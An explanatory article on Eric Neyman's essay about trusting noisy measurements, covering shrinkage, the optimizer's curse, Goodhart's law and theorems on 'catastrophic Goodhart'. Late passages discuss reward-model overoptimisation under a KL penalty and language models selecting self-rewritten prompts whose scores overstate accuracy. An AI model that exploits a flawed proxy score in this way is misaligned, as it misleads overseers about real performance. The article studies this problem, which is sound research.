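# Eric Neyman's "How much do you believe your results?": choosing the top scorer when measurements are noisy

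## The post's question, and trials whose noise level is known

*How much do you believe your results?* (2023) is an essay by Eric Neyman about how far to trust a measurement that contains random error, especially the best result out of many. Neyman argues that if a health agency runs thousands of trials and promotes the treatment with the highest score, that treatment is usually a good deal worse than its score, and under some conditions one can work out by how much. Later in the essay, he considers trials whose noise levels are unknown, where a higher score can suggest a worse treatment than a lower score would. The same problem arises wherever people select hard on an imperfect measure, which is why the essay is tagged "Goodhart's law", after the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

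Neyman is a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, and before that wrote a doctoral thesis at Columbia University on reasoning under uncertainty. The essay was published on 6 May 2023 on Neyman's own blog and on LessWrong, a forum for writing about reasoning and AI. LessWrong's moderators curated (recommended) it, and the curator praised it for getting something new out of a few simple equations and no new data. It later joined the site's "Best of LessWrong 2023" collection. In the retrospective on that year's posts, 408 people voted, and *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* lists the essay in eighth place.

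The quality of a treatment is its true value, which nobody can see. Its performance, or score, is its measured result in the trial, which equals quality plus noise. Noise is random error of the kind that a small sample of patients produces. The standard deviation describes how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. When independent quantities are added together, their variances add but their standard deviations do not.

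In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the average. A value more than 4 standard deviations above average turns up about once in 32,000 draws, and a value more than 8 above about once in 1.6 quadrillion. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls at least as fast as an exponential, as it does in the normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, a power law in which the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³ is heavy-tailed. Doubling the threshold makes exceeding it eight times rarer, whereas going from 4 to 8 standard deviations in a normal distribution makes it about fifty billion times rarer. When the director of the trials knows how noisy they are, Neyman uses only normal distributions, so every tail is light.

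### One noise level

Neyman asks the reader to imagine directing a government programme that tests 2,000 health interventions in randomised controlled trials. The interventions' quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (The units don't matter much; Neyman suggests something like one year of healthy life per ten thousand dollars.) The trials are unbiased, so over many repeated trials, an intervention with quality 0.7 would score about 0.7 on average. But each trial is small, and its noise is also normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The scores therefore have variance 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

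The essay then asks whether two statements are true or false. The first is that the intervention with the highest score also has the highest expected quality, given what the director knows. This is true. The second is that an intervention with score P has an expected quality of P. This is false; the expected quality is half of P. The second answer feels wrong because an unbiased trial sounds like one whose results can be taken at face value.

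Predicting scores from quality is different from predicting quality from scores. On a plot with quality on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, the interventions form a tilted ellipse. Interventions of quality 2 lie in a vertical slice of that ellipse. Their scores average 2 because the noise averages zero, so the line that predicts performance from quality has slope 1. The director, however, knows the score and has to predict quality from it. If the score is 4, the director has to look along a horizontal slice, which contains a few interventions of quality near 4 that had ordinary luck and many more of lower quality that had good luck, because lower-quality interventions are more common to begin with.

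How far should the estimate fall? A score of 4 is the sum of two independent numbers, quality and noise, which come from the same distribution. Nothing distinguishes one from the other, so on average each contributes 2:

E[Quality | Performance = P] = 0.5 · P

(The eye tends to pick out another line altogether, the long axis of the ellipse, which has a slope of about 1.6 in this plot. It marks the direction in which the points vary most and is no use for predicting either quantity from the other.)

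One commenter asked why the relationship should be a straight line. For normal distributions, the chance of quality q is proportional to exp(−q²/2), and the chance of the noise that would turn q into a score of P is proportional to exp(−(P−q)²/2). Multiplying the two and completing the square gives a constant times exp(−(q−P/2)²), a bell curve centred on P/2 with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the expected quality is always half the score. After a score of 4, the director should expect a quality of 2, and the chance that the true quality is 4 or more is only about one in 430.

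When quality and noise have different variances, the half becomes a more general shrinkage factor:

shrinkage factor = Var(Quality) / (Var(Quality) + Var(noise))

The factor is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between interventions. The director multiplies a score's distance from the average by this factor, then adds the average. The factor depends only on the ratio of the noise variance to the variance in true quality, so the director should believe a trial with twice the noise just as much if the true qualities in its field are also twice as spread out.

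It is easy to make a mistake here, and a well-known earlier post, *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014), made one. The post correctly explains why the people who are most extreme on a predictor are seldom the most extreme on the outcome. For example, the tallest basketball players are not the best ones, and the fastest servers do not top the tennis rankings. People at +3 standard deviations on the predictor far outnumber people at +4, so some of them will have had much better luck with everything else that matters. But the post also includes a mistaken calculation, in which an R-squared of 0.5 (the predictor accounts for half the variance in the outcome) turns +4 standard deviations on the predictor into an expected +2 on the outcome.

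In December 2024 a LessWrong reviewer of Neyman's essay pointed out that this is wrong. R-squared is the square of the correlation, and when both quantities are measured in their own standard deviations, the multiplier is the correlation. With an R-squared of 0.5 the correlation is about 0.71, so +4 becomes +2.83. Neyman's trials have this R-squared and give the same result. A score 4 standard deviations above average is 5.66 in raw units, half of that is 2.83, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. Neyman correctly halves raw scores, but Lewis halved standardised ones. Lewis's broader claim still holds, but the error matters this far above average, because one intervention in 44 reaches +2 and only one in about 430 reaches +2.83.

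### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the director picks the intervention with the highest score. The highest of 2,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, which for these scores is about 4.9. The expected quality of that intervention is only about 2.4, so the director would be wrong to promise the health secretary 4.9. Picking it is still correct, because every other intervention has a lower expected quality. It is probably not the best of the 2,000, whose quality should be around 3.4, but the director can't tell which one that is.

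Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value, and takes that estimate at face value, should expect the option to turn out worse than estimated, even when each estimate is unbiased. Their simplest example has three options, all truly worth 0, with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average. This gap grows with the number of options. With thirty, it is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

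Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler traced the discrepancy to an error in their simulation. When the true values of the three options are separated by 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as originally reported. At a separation of 2 it is still 0.21, even though the chooser picks the best option 92 percent of the time.

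Neyman remarks that the halving applies to all 2,000 trials and does not come from selecting the best ones. Smith and Winkler attribute the overestimate to selection. Both are right, because scores are unbiased for a given quality, but the director knows the score and has to estimate the quality. A score of 4 overstates quality by 2 on average and a score of −4 understates it by 2, so the errors cancel across all the trials. Picking the top score means picking from the high end, where scores tend to overstate quality. Once the director has halved the score, no further deduction for selection is needed. A score of 4.9 implies an expected quality of about 2.4 whether it was the best of 2,000 trials or the only one.

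Smith and Winkler recommend the same remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism." The evaluator starts with a prior belief about how true values are spread, combines it with the estimates using Bayes' rule, and chooses based on the result. This removes the bias if the prior and the noise level are right. The blogger titotal tested this in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026) by simulating an evaluation of 30 charities. The true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives and the estimation errors had a standard deviation of 50, so the shrinkage factor was 0.8. Over ten thousand runs, the raw estimate for the top charity was typically about 50 lives too high. After shrinkage, it was as likely to be too low as too high. Real evaluations are harder because the evaluator doesn't know either standard deviation, and the spread of the observed estimates combines the two.

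*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections in simulated experiments. None was best throughout, and the uncorrected estimate did best when the treatments differed a lot. The same curse affects self-improving AI systems. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), language models rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored highest. Their final scores overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the selection test had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

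### Two noise levels

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman, whose work on the problem dates from 2007, stresses that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate and that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions. This is true when all the trials are equally noisy, because correcting the estimates multiplies every score by the same positive number, which doesn't change the ranking. It is no longer true when some trials are noisier than others, as in Neyman's next example.

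The director gets another 2,000 trials. A thousand have noise with a standard deviation of 1, as before. The other thousand test more complex interventions on smaller samples, and their noise has a standard deviation of 3. Quality has the same distribution in both groups, and the director knows which group each trial belongs to.

For the low-noise trials the shrinkage factor is still 0.5. For the noisy ones Neyman looks for the constant β in E[Quality] = β · Performance by working out the average of quality times performance in two ways. Write Q for quality and P for performance. Since P is Q plus noise, and the noise is independent of Q and averages zero,

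E[Q · P] = E[Q · (Q + noise)] = E[Q²] = Var(Q) = 1

But one can also average over quality for each score first, and then over the scores:

E[Q · P] = E[P · E[Q | P]] = E[P · βP] = β · E[P²] = 10β

The 10 is the variance of the noisy scores, with 1 from quality and 9 from noise. So 10β = 1, which gives β = 0.1. The same steps give the general formula if Var(Quality) and Var(noise) replace the 1 and the 9. Tripling the noise level cuts the fraction of a score to believe from a half to a tenth.

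A director who ranks by raw score will favor the noisy group, where more than twenty interventions score above 6 and the best scores about 10. But the expected quality of that top-scoring intervention is only about 1, which puts it at the 84th percentile of all interventions. The best low-noise trial scores only about 4.6, but its expected quality is higher, at about 2.3.

| Group of 1,000 trials | Shrinkage factor | Best score, on average | Expected quality behind it |
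|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 1, average quality 0 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Noise 3, average quality 0 | 0.1 | about 10 | 1.0 |
| Noise 3, average quality 1 | 0.1 | about 11 | 2.0 |

In Neyman's story, the health department can promote ten interventions. Ranking by raw score would fill all ten places from the noisy group, with an average quality of roughly 0.8, whereas ranking by expected quality would fill them from the low-noise group, with an average of roughly 1.9. The curse therefore makes the decision much worse here. titotal found a similar result in a version with error spreads of 50 and 200 lives. The naive evaluator chose a speculative charity 93 percent of the time and would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative ones.

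How many of the top places a group takes depends on how widely its expected qualities spread after shrinkage. Their standard deviation is 0.71 in the low-noise group and 0.32 in the noisy group (these are also the correlations between quality and score, the same multiplier the reviewer used). The noisy group contains just as many excellent interventions, but its trials can't identify them. Neyman concludes that the director, knowing this at the outset, would have made those trials far less noisy or not run them.

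The last row of the table belongs to a variant that Neyman introduces with "It gets worse." Suppose the noisy interventions really are better, by a full standard deviation on average. Neyman finds this fairly realistic, since people may already have picked over the interventions that are easy to assess. An average noisy intervention is now as good as one at the 84th percentile of the low-noise group. The director still believes a tenth of a score, but of its distance from the new average:

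E[Quality] = 1 + 0.1 · (Performance − 1)

The highest score among the noisy trials is about 11, which gives that trial an expected quality of about 2.0, below the 2.3 for the low-noise group. Both figures vary by chance, and the low-noise group supplies the overall winner about 85 percent of the time. The noisy group would need an average lead of nearly 1.3 standard deviations to match the low-noise group.

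But this holds only at the very top. With the one-standard-deviation lead, the ten interventions with the highest expected quality would include about five from each group, while the top hundred would include about eighty from the noisy group.

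## When the noise level is unknown, a higher score can mean lower expected quality

In the fourth part of the essay, Neyman now imagines an outside academic who finds 2,000 published scores with no statement of how noisy each trial was. The academic can roughly estimate the noise from sample sizes, but suspects that most of it comes from methodological choices and local circumstances. Some of these were never reported in the papers, and nobody has time to investigate them all.

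### Two possible noise levels

The academic does know that, as in the director's second batch, half the trials have a noise level of 1 and half have a noise level of 3, with the same spread of quality in both. So the score is evidence about both the treatment and which kind of trial produced the score.

Bayes' rule compares how often each kind of trial would produce a score of P, which gives the probability r that the trial had low noise:

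r = (1/√2) exp(−P²/4) / [(1/√2) exp(−P²/4) + (1/√10) exp(−P²/20)]

With probability r the academic should believe half the score, and otherwise a tenth of it:

E[Quality] = r(0.5P) + (1 − r)(0.1P)

The first formula is easier to read as odds. The odds of low noise to high noise are √5 · exp(−P²/5), which is about 2.2 to 1 at a score of 0, about 1 to 1 at a score of 2, and about 1 to 26 at a score of 4.5.

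| Score | Chance that the noise level is 1 | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 39% | 0.64 |
| 4.5 | 4% | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.60 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 1.0 |

Expected quality rises until the score is about 2.6, falls until about 4.5, and then rises again. In the falling stretch, each extra point would still raise expected quality if the academic knew the noise level. But it also makes it much more likely that the trial was noisy, and a noisy trial's score counts for only a fifth as much. Past 6, the trial was almost certainly noisy, so expected quality rises by a tenth of a point for each point of score. Expected quality is no higher at a score of 6 than at a score of 2.

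Finance researchers had found the same effect in a different setting. Hautsch, Hess and Müller (2008), in *Price Adjustment to News with Uncertain Precision*, built on a 1996 model by Subramanyam in which traders see a surprising figure and don't know how reliable it is. They proved that the fraction of a surprise worth believing always falls as the surprise grows, whatever the traders believed beforehand about its reliability. They also worked out when the whole update shrinks, and not just the fraction. In the terms of Neyman's trials, where quality has variance 1, the slope of expected quality against score is

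slope = (average shrinkage factor) − P² · (variance of the shrinkage factor)

where both the average and the variance are the academic's, after seeing the score. If the noise level is known, the variance is zero and the slope never changes. At a score of 3 in the example above, the average factor is 0.21 and the second term is 0.28, so expected quality is falling.

Hautsch and colleagues found the S-shaped response that their model predicts in US Treasury bond futures prices just after employment reports, with prices moving less per unit of surprise when the surprise was large. Prices also moved more when the history of revisions suggested that the new figure was reliable. Neyman's academic has no outside clues of this kind.

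The treatment with the highest score is still the best choice. The best of the 2,000 scores will be about 10, and its expected quality of 1.0 is higher than that of any score near 2.6. A department with ten places to fill should also take the ten highest scores, though it would do much worse than the director, who knew which trials were which. With a hundred places, taking the highest scores is no longer best. The department should take the twenty or so scores above 6.4, then scores close to 2.6, and skip those around 4 or 5.

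Neyman also plots a version in which the noisy trials have a noise level of 10, and calls the chart "kind of ridiculous." A score from such a trial implies an expected quality of only 1/101 of that score. Across all trials, expected quality peaks at about 0.77 for a score near 2.4, falls to about 0.06 at a score of 6, and then rises slowly. The top score in the batch would be about 33, where expected quality is still only about 0.3, so the highest score is now the wrong choice.

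### A whole range of noise levels

Neyman next lets the noise level vary continuously, since real trials don't come in just two kinds. The noise level follows a log-normal distribution, so its logarithm is normally distributed, with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.7. The median noise level is about 2. A little over half of trials have a noise level between 1 and 3, and roughly one in ninety has a noise level above 10.

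The calculation is the same as before, except that it averages over all possible noise levels instead of two. Expected quality now peaks at 0.57, for a score of about 2.8, and keeps falling as the score rises further. It is about 0.49 at a score of 5, 0.34 at 10 and 0.22 at 20. In the two-level model, the academic could be sure that no trial had a noise level above 3, so a large enough score had to be evidence of quality. Here the noise level has no upper limit, so a noisier trial can explain even a very high score.

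A quality of 0.57 is at the 72nd percentile, so no score can raise a treatment's expected quality into the top quarter. Four treatments picked at random would have about a 74 percent chance of including one with a quality above 0.57. In a footnote, Neyman concludes that, oddly, experimenters with rational readers should hope for results that are good but not very good.

The choice between the two rules now matters even for a single pick. Among 2,000 such trials, the highest score would typically be around 25, and that treatment's expected quality would be about 0.2. A reader who goes by expected quality would instead choose one of the many trials that scored about 2.8, where the expected quality is nearly three times as high.

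The log-normal here describes the noise level, not the noise itself. Once the level is fixed, the noise in any one trial is normal. When the level is unknown, the noise follows a blend of narrow and wide bell curves, which statisticians call a scale mixture of normals. In *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, Taleb and Cirillo (2019) show that uncertainty about a normal distribution's standard deviation is enough to fatten the tails. With a log-normal noise level, the blend is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. About one trial in a thousand scores above 20, whereas a normal distribution with the same variance would produce such a score about once in 300 million. A blend of two noise levels isn't heavy-tailed, because beyond a certain point it behaves like the wider of its two normals. This is why expected quality recovered in the first example and doesn't in the second.

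### How much depends on the chosen distributions

Neyman ends his essay with several questions, including what happens if both quality and noise have fatter tails than the model allows. Fabien Roger ran a short simulation of this and posted the findings in a comment on the essay. He found that the top studies could be trusted when quality had the fatter tail or was larger, and couldn't be trusted at all when noise had the fatter tail or was larger. When both had the same distribution, expected quality seemed to be half the score, whatever that distribution was. This last result is exact, because the score is the sum of quality and noise, which are then interchangeable. Roger advised ignoring anything that probably has more noise than signal and taking the rest seriously without correcting it.

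That advice could be more precise. Even when normal noise is only half as large as the spread in quality, as in titotal's simulated charities, the uncorrected score is 25 percent too high. "Bigger" and "fatter-tailed" noise also have different effects. If the noise is normal and its size is known, a higher score never means lower expected quality, however large the noise is. That can happen only when the tails differ.

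Roger also tried making the noise proportional to quality, and the top studies became trustworthy again because the noisiest trials were now testing the best treatments. Roger found this assumption strange, but in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Neyman called something close to it "not crazy" because a measurement's error might well be proportional to the size of the effect.

That discussion began with an objection from Karthik Tadepalli, who argued that the essay's results need true quality to vary about as much as the noise does. If the best intervention is 10 standard deviations above the mean, normal errors hardly affect the estimate of it. He added that errors in trials should be normal, because the central limit theorem makes the average over many patients approximately normal. Neyman replied that the log-normal represented the reader's uncertainty about the standard error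 (the noise level), which one can estimate well in a clean experiment but seldom in the messier studies people have to rely on. The two were partly talking about different errors. The central limit theorem applies to chance differences in which patients enrolled, but not to errors from a badly chosen comparison group, which were the sort of noise the academic in the story was worried about. Tadepalli's point about fat-tailed quality is harder to answer, and the essay's model doesn't address it.

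When LessWrong reviewed the posts of 2023, a commenter called bhauth made the related complaint that the essay makes its choice of a normal distribution for quality and a log-normal for error (strictly, for the level of error) look natural and inevitable. bhauth would have preferred the essay to overlay two general distributions and say that a very high score is mostly error if the error has the fatter tail, and that the opposite case is just as possible. In a review of his own post, Neyman addressed robustness by pointing to Roger's comment, which he read as showing that the surprising results survive when the noise is heavier-tailed than the signal. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it more or less grants bhauth's point, because bhauth wanted that condition stated at the start.

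### GiveWell's earlier version

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, commented under the essay that a similar example appeared in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a GiveWell post by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator. The post criticized donors who rank charities by rough calculations and treat unreliable estimates the same as reliable ones.

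Suppose the value of one's possible actions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and somebody claims that a particular action is worth X. The claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The usual shrinkage gives

expected value = X / (X² + 1)

This is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.01 when X is 100. Karnofsky applied it to "Pascal's mugging," a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens some unimaginably large harm. A donor who decides the threat is 99.99 percent likely to be nonsense, and so multiplies the harm by 0.0001, may feel very cautious, but would still hand over the money if the threat were big enough, whereas under the formula a bigger threat counts for less.

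The two arguments reach the dip differently. GiveWell assumes that the error is as large as the claim, while Neyman's academic assumes no such link but infers a large error from a large score. GiveWell's assumption resembles Roger's proportional noise, which had the opposite effect. Roger's noise grows with a treatment's true quality, so an extreme result suggests a good treatment, whereas GiveWell's error grows with the claim, and anyone can make an extreme claim about anything.

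The philosopher Toby Ord, replying under the GiveWell post, agreed that estimates need adjusting towards a prior but denied that the prior in the mugging case should be normal or log-normal. The formula does depend on the shape of the prior's tails. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, restated the view with very fat-tailed distributions and still concluded that a less certain model should carry less weight. However, that version uses medians because the fat tails made the means unrealistically high, and a donor maximising expected value cares about the mean.

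### Noisy and partial measurements

If these discounts apply to charity, they seem to favour malaria nets over, say, research with a small chance of averting a catastrophe. In his review, Neyman accepts that this is a point for the well-evidenced options, but he still thinks the best-looking speculative ones are better. This is because he thinks "speculative" mostly describes partial measurements and, to a lesser extent, noisy ones.

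A partial measurement measures some effects exactly and omits the others. Suppose a treatment's short-term effects are known to be worth 4, and its long-term effects are unknown but average zero whatever the short-term effects are. The best estimate of its total quality is then 4, with no shrinkage. The actual total may be far from 4, but it is as likely to be higher as lower if the distribution of long-term effects is symmetric.

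Both kinds of measurement can be called unbiased. If M is the measurement and Q is quality, a noisy measurement satisfies E[M | Q] = Q, which means that the average measurement among treatments of a given quality equals that quality. A partial measurement satisfies E[Q | M] = M, which means that the average quality among treatments with a given measurement equals that measurement. Neyman says that only a perfect measurement could satisfy both equations. Noise makes measurements vary more than the quality behind them, while leaving effects out makes them vary less.

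The averaging trick that produced the factor of 0.1 also proves this. If E[M | Q] = Q, then E[QM] = E[Q²]. If E[Q | M] = M, then E[QM] = E[M²]. Putting the two together,

E[(Q − M)²] = E[Q²] − 2E[QM] + E[M²] = 0

so M always equals Q. (The variances have to be finite.) The result was already known in statistics. Bickel and Blackwell, in *A Note on Bayes Estimates*, cite it as a theorem about squared error and extend it to other ways of penalising mistakes.

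Neyman thinks real measurements are both noisy and incomplete, but much more incomplete than noisy. His example is a $5,000 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which might save one child's life, or about 50 years of healthy life. That figure leaves out the suffering of the farmed animals the child will grow up to eat. It also leaves out the child's one-in-eight-billion share in deciding humanity's future, which he thinks outweighs both other effects. He says the essay's discounts don't apply to omissions like these.

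He also says he hasn't thought the argument through very much. Its weakness is that leaving effects out is harmless only if they average zero given what was measured. People who advocate a speculative project choose which effects to count, and they are likely to start with the ones that make it look good. GiveWell reported that the more its staff dug into cost-effectiveness estimates, the more unwarranted optimism they found. Speculative estimates also tend to be several guesses multiplied together, and a bad guess about a counted effect is noise in the ordinary sense. So the case for the best speculative charities depends on how much of the error in their estimates comes from omitted effects and how much from bad guesses, which Neyman doesn't measure.

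### The essay's advice

Neyman ends with advice about noisy measurements, which he means to apply well beyond clinical trials. He would count someone noticing that they feel better on days they eat broccoli as encountering a study. His main recommendation is to ask how much any result should change one's prior view. For a noisy study, the answer may be "pretty much not at all."

Neyman also came to think that reducing noise matters more than he would have naively guessed. But if the noise is all sampling error, cutting its level from 3 to 1 takes nine times as many patients. Readers should look at how noisy a study is, which depends on more than its sample size.

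Neyman's last piece of advice is not to put much trust in the only attempt to estimate an effect, unless it was done really well. A second attempt averages out some of the luck and also gives some evidence about the noise level. If one trial scores 10 and a repeat scores 1, at least one of them was very noisy.

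## What has been proved about selecting on a flawed score

Neyman's log-normal example shows that a higher score can be evidence that an option is worse, but he doesn't work out which kinds of noise have this effect. Other researchers have proved when it happens, mostly while trying to make Goodhart's law precise.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that patterns in data usually break down when policymakers try to use them for control. People now use the name "Goodhart's law" for several different problems. Garrabrant (2017) separated four of them in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, using basketball players' height as the running example.

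In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, choosing basketball players by height also selects for the difference between height and skill, so a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6′3″. In the extremal form, the highest scores come from cases unlike the ones where people first noticed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. In the causal form, someone changes one quantity hoping to change another that is only correlated with it, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. In the adversarial form, other people exploit the measure, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

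Neyman's trials are examples of the regressional form of Goodhart's law, because nobody is gaming them and the noise is unrelated to quality. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model the score in this form as the true goal plus normal noise, which is Neyman's first example. Garrabrant thought it the most benign of the four forms and advised choosing the option with the highest score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes it as the easiest form to beat: "just use Bayes!" Garrabrant's advice fails in Neyman's log-normal example, where the problem is purely regressional but the top scorer is the wrong choice. Bayes' rule finds the right choice there, but only for a reader who knows how the noise is distributed.

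### Why normal noise of one level is safe

Most of this literature writes V for quality, X for noise and U = V + X for the score. Suppose X is normal with a known standard deviation σ and is independent of V, while V can have any distribution at all. Then

slope of E[V | U = u] = Var(V | U = u) / σ²

The numerator is the variance in quality that remains once the score is known. A variance can't be negative, so expected quality never falls as the score rises. In Neyman's first example, the remaining variance is 0.5 and the noise variance is 1, so the slope is 0.5. For the trials with a noise level of 3, the slope is 0.9 divided by 9, or 0.1.

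In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the formula for quality with a limited range, and the same algebra works without the limit. Raising the score by a small amount d multiplies the weight on each possible quality v by a factor proportional to exp(vd/σ²). This factor is larger for higher v, so the weight always moves towards higher quality.

They also found that a higher score never means lower expected quality, whatever the distribution of quality, if and only if the independent noise is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never bends upwards. A single normal distribution is log-concave, but Neyman's blend of two noise levels is not. The logarithm of the blend's density bends upwards where the narrow bell curve gives way to the wide one, and this bend produced the dip in expected quality.

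### Where an extreme score comes from

Thomas and Kwa (2023) wrote *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* independently of Neyman's post but call it "something of a sequel." In their model, the chooser discards every option whose score U is below a threshold t. They ask how the average quality V of the remaining options, E[V | U ≥ t], changes as t rises.

Suppose quality and noise are both standard normal and add up to 8. The density at quality 4 and noise 4 is proportional to exp(−16), while the density at quality 8 and noise 0 is proportional to exp(−32). The even split is therefore about nine million times as likely. So a very high score nearly always reflects both substantial quality and substantial luck.

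If quality and noise both have heavy-tailed densities proportional to exp(−√|x|) and add up to 100, the joint density of an even split is proportional to exp(−2√50), or about exp(−14.1). When one source contributes the whole 100, the joint density is proportional to exp(−10), which makes that outcome about 63 times as likely as the even split. An extreme score therefore comes almost wholly from quality or almost wholly from noise, with even odds if the two have the same distribution.

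Noise then needs to be only modestly more spread out than quality to make selection useless. If quality is half as spread out as noise, the odds that noise produced a high score keep growing as the threshold rises, and in the limit the selected options are no better than average. Thomas and Kwa named this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". The name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing an old skill, so "catastrophic" here means that selection achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster.

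### The two theorems

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, set out the results formally. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean. The first says that

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

if two further conditions hold. First, the noise must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that, for large x, the sum of two independent draws exceeds x about twice as often as a single draw does, because one big draw is nearly always responsible. Second, the tail of quality must be sufficiently lighter than the tail of the noise:

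tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1

Even when noise causes nearly all the extreme scores, the average quality among them can grow without limit. Suppose the chance of exceeding t falls as 1/t³ for noise and as 1/t³·⁵ for quality. Quality then produces only about one in √t of the scores above t, but in those cases it is at least about t, so they add roughly √t to the average. If the tail of quality fell as 1/t⁵ instead, they would add only about 1/t, and the theorem would apply.

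The proof groups the surviving options by quality, using a cut-off h that grows slowly with t. An option with quality V between −h and h needs noise of at least t − V to survive. Because the noise has a subexponential tail, this is almost as unlikely as noise of at least t when t is large, so these options survive in almost their original proportions. Options with quality between h and t − h need to be both good and lucky, which is too rare to affect the average. Options above t − h could survive with little noise, but the second condition makes them too rare as well. Options below −h are rare to begin with and need even more noise.

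Neyman's log-normal case meets all of these conditions. Log-normal uncertainty about the noise level gives the noise a subexponential tail, and the normal tail of quality is lighter by more than any power of t. So as the threshold rises, the average quality above it must return to 0, the average for all treatments. The expected quality at an individual score also falls back toward 0, and is about 0.07 at a score of 100.

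The second theorem gives conditions for success:

if P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 and V has no upper bound, then E[V | U ≥ t] → ∞

The condition is that, far enough into the tail, each extra point of noise reduces the probability by as large a factor as one likes. Normal noise satisfies it. For any quality level c, an option below c needs more than t − c points of noise to pass the threshold t, while one above c + 1 needs at most t − c − 1. As t rises, that one-point difference makes the worse option's chance of passing vanishingly small compared with the better one's, so nearly all the survivors are above c. This holds for any distribution of quality, including heavy-tailed ones.

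Neyman's blend of two noise levels also satisfies the second theorem, even though expected quality dips before rising again. The theorems describe only the limit, so Kwa and colleagues simulated what happens before it. They drew up to 65,536 options and kept the highest scorer, with quality twice as spread out as noise. Under normal noise, quality kept improving as the number of options grew. Under log-normal and Student-t noise (a bell-shaped family with power-law tails), quality improved at first, but in five of six cases it began to decline somewhere between a hundred and a thousand options.

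El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separately found a similar distinction. Normal noise produced only a very weak Goodhart effect. When the noise had a power-law tail thicker than the tail of quality, score and quality were negatively correlated among the top scores.

### When quality has a maximum

Neither theorem covers noise with exponential tails, and the second theorem's conclusion that quality grows without limit can't hold where quality has a ceiling, as it does when an answer is either right or wrong. Gui and colleagues cover both cases, showing that when noise is independent and quality has a limited range, the outcome depends on how much rarer noise becomes, far out in the tail, with each additional point.

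Suppose half the options are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. To reach the same score, a bad option needs one more point of noise than a good one. With normal noise, that extra point becomes increasingly unlikely as the score rises, so the chance that an extreme scorer is good approaches 100 percent. With Laplace noise, which has exponential tails, each extra point is less likely by a fixed factor. If that factor is e, the odds that a high scorer is good stay at e to 1, or about 73 percent, however high the score. With heavy-tailed noise, one more point eventually becomes almost as likely as one less, so the chance falls back toward 50 percent, the same as for a random pick.

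Best-of-N selection means drawing N options and keeping the highest-scoring one. With heavy-tailed noise, there is a best value of N, provided some N beats a random pick. Gui and colleagues calculated it for the same half-and-half mixture with Student-t noise, whose tail gets lighter as its degrees of freedom increase. The best N was 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five. Tripling the size of the noise hardly changed these numbers.

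A small amount of heavy-tailed noise is enough to make the quality of the top scorer eventually decline as N grows. If one score in 10,000 comes from a heavy-tailed glitch and the rest have normal noise, the expected quality of the best-of-N choice still falls back to the average. But at N = 100, the glitch changes expected quality by at most 1 percent of the range of quality, so a test of that size would probably miss it. More generally, good results up to one value of N can't show that a larger N is safe. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from earlier theorems of this kind that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance and should therefore limit how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. However, the decline could equally lie beyond any N that anyone would use.

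When AI developers train a language model to score well on a reward model, which stands in for human judgement, they usually limit its drift from the base model by penalising it. They measure the drift by KL divergence, which is small when the two models give similar probabilities to the same answers. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can't rule out the failure if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. Raising the chance of a score above a million from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000 adds more than 10 to the average score, but adds only about 0.0003 to the divergence. With a threshold higher than a million, the gain can be arbitrarily large and the divergence arbitrarily small. If quality is light-tailed, a divergence that small leaves average quality almost unchanged. The proof shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that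 training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, in which case quality might still improve.

### When the noise depends on quality

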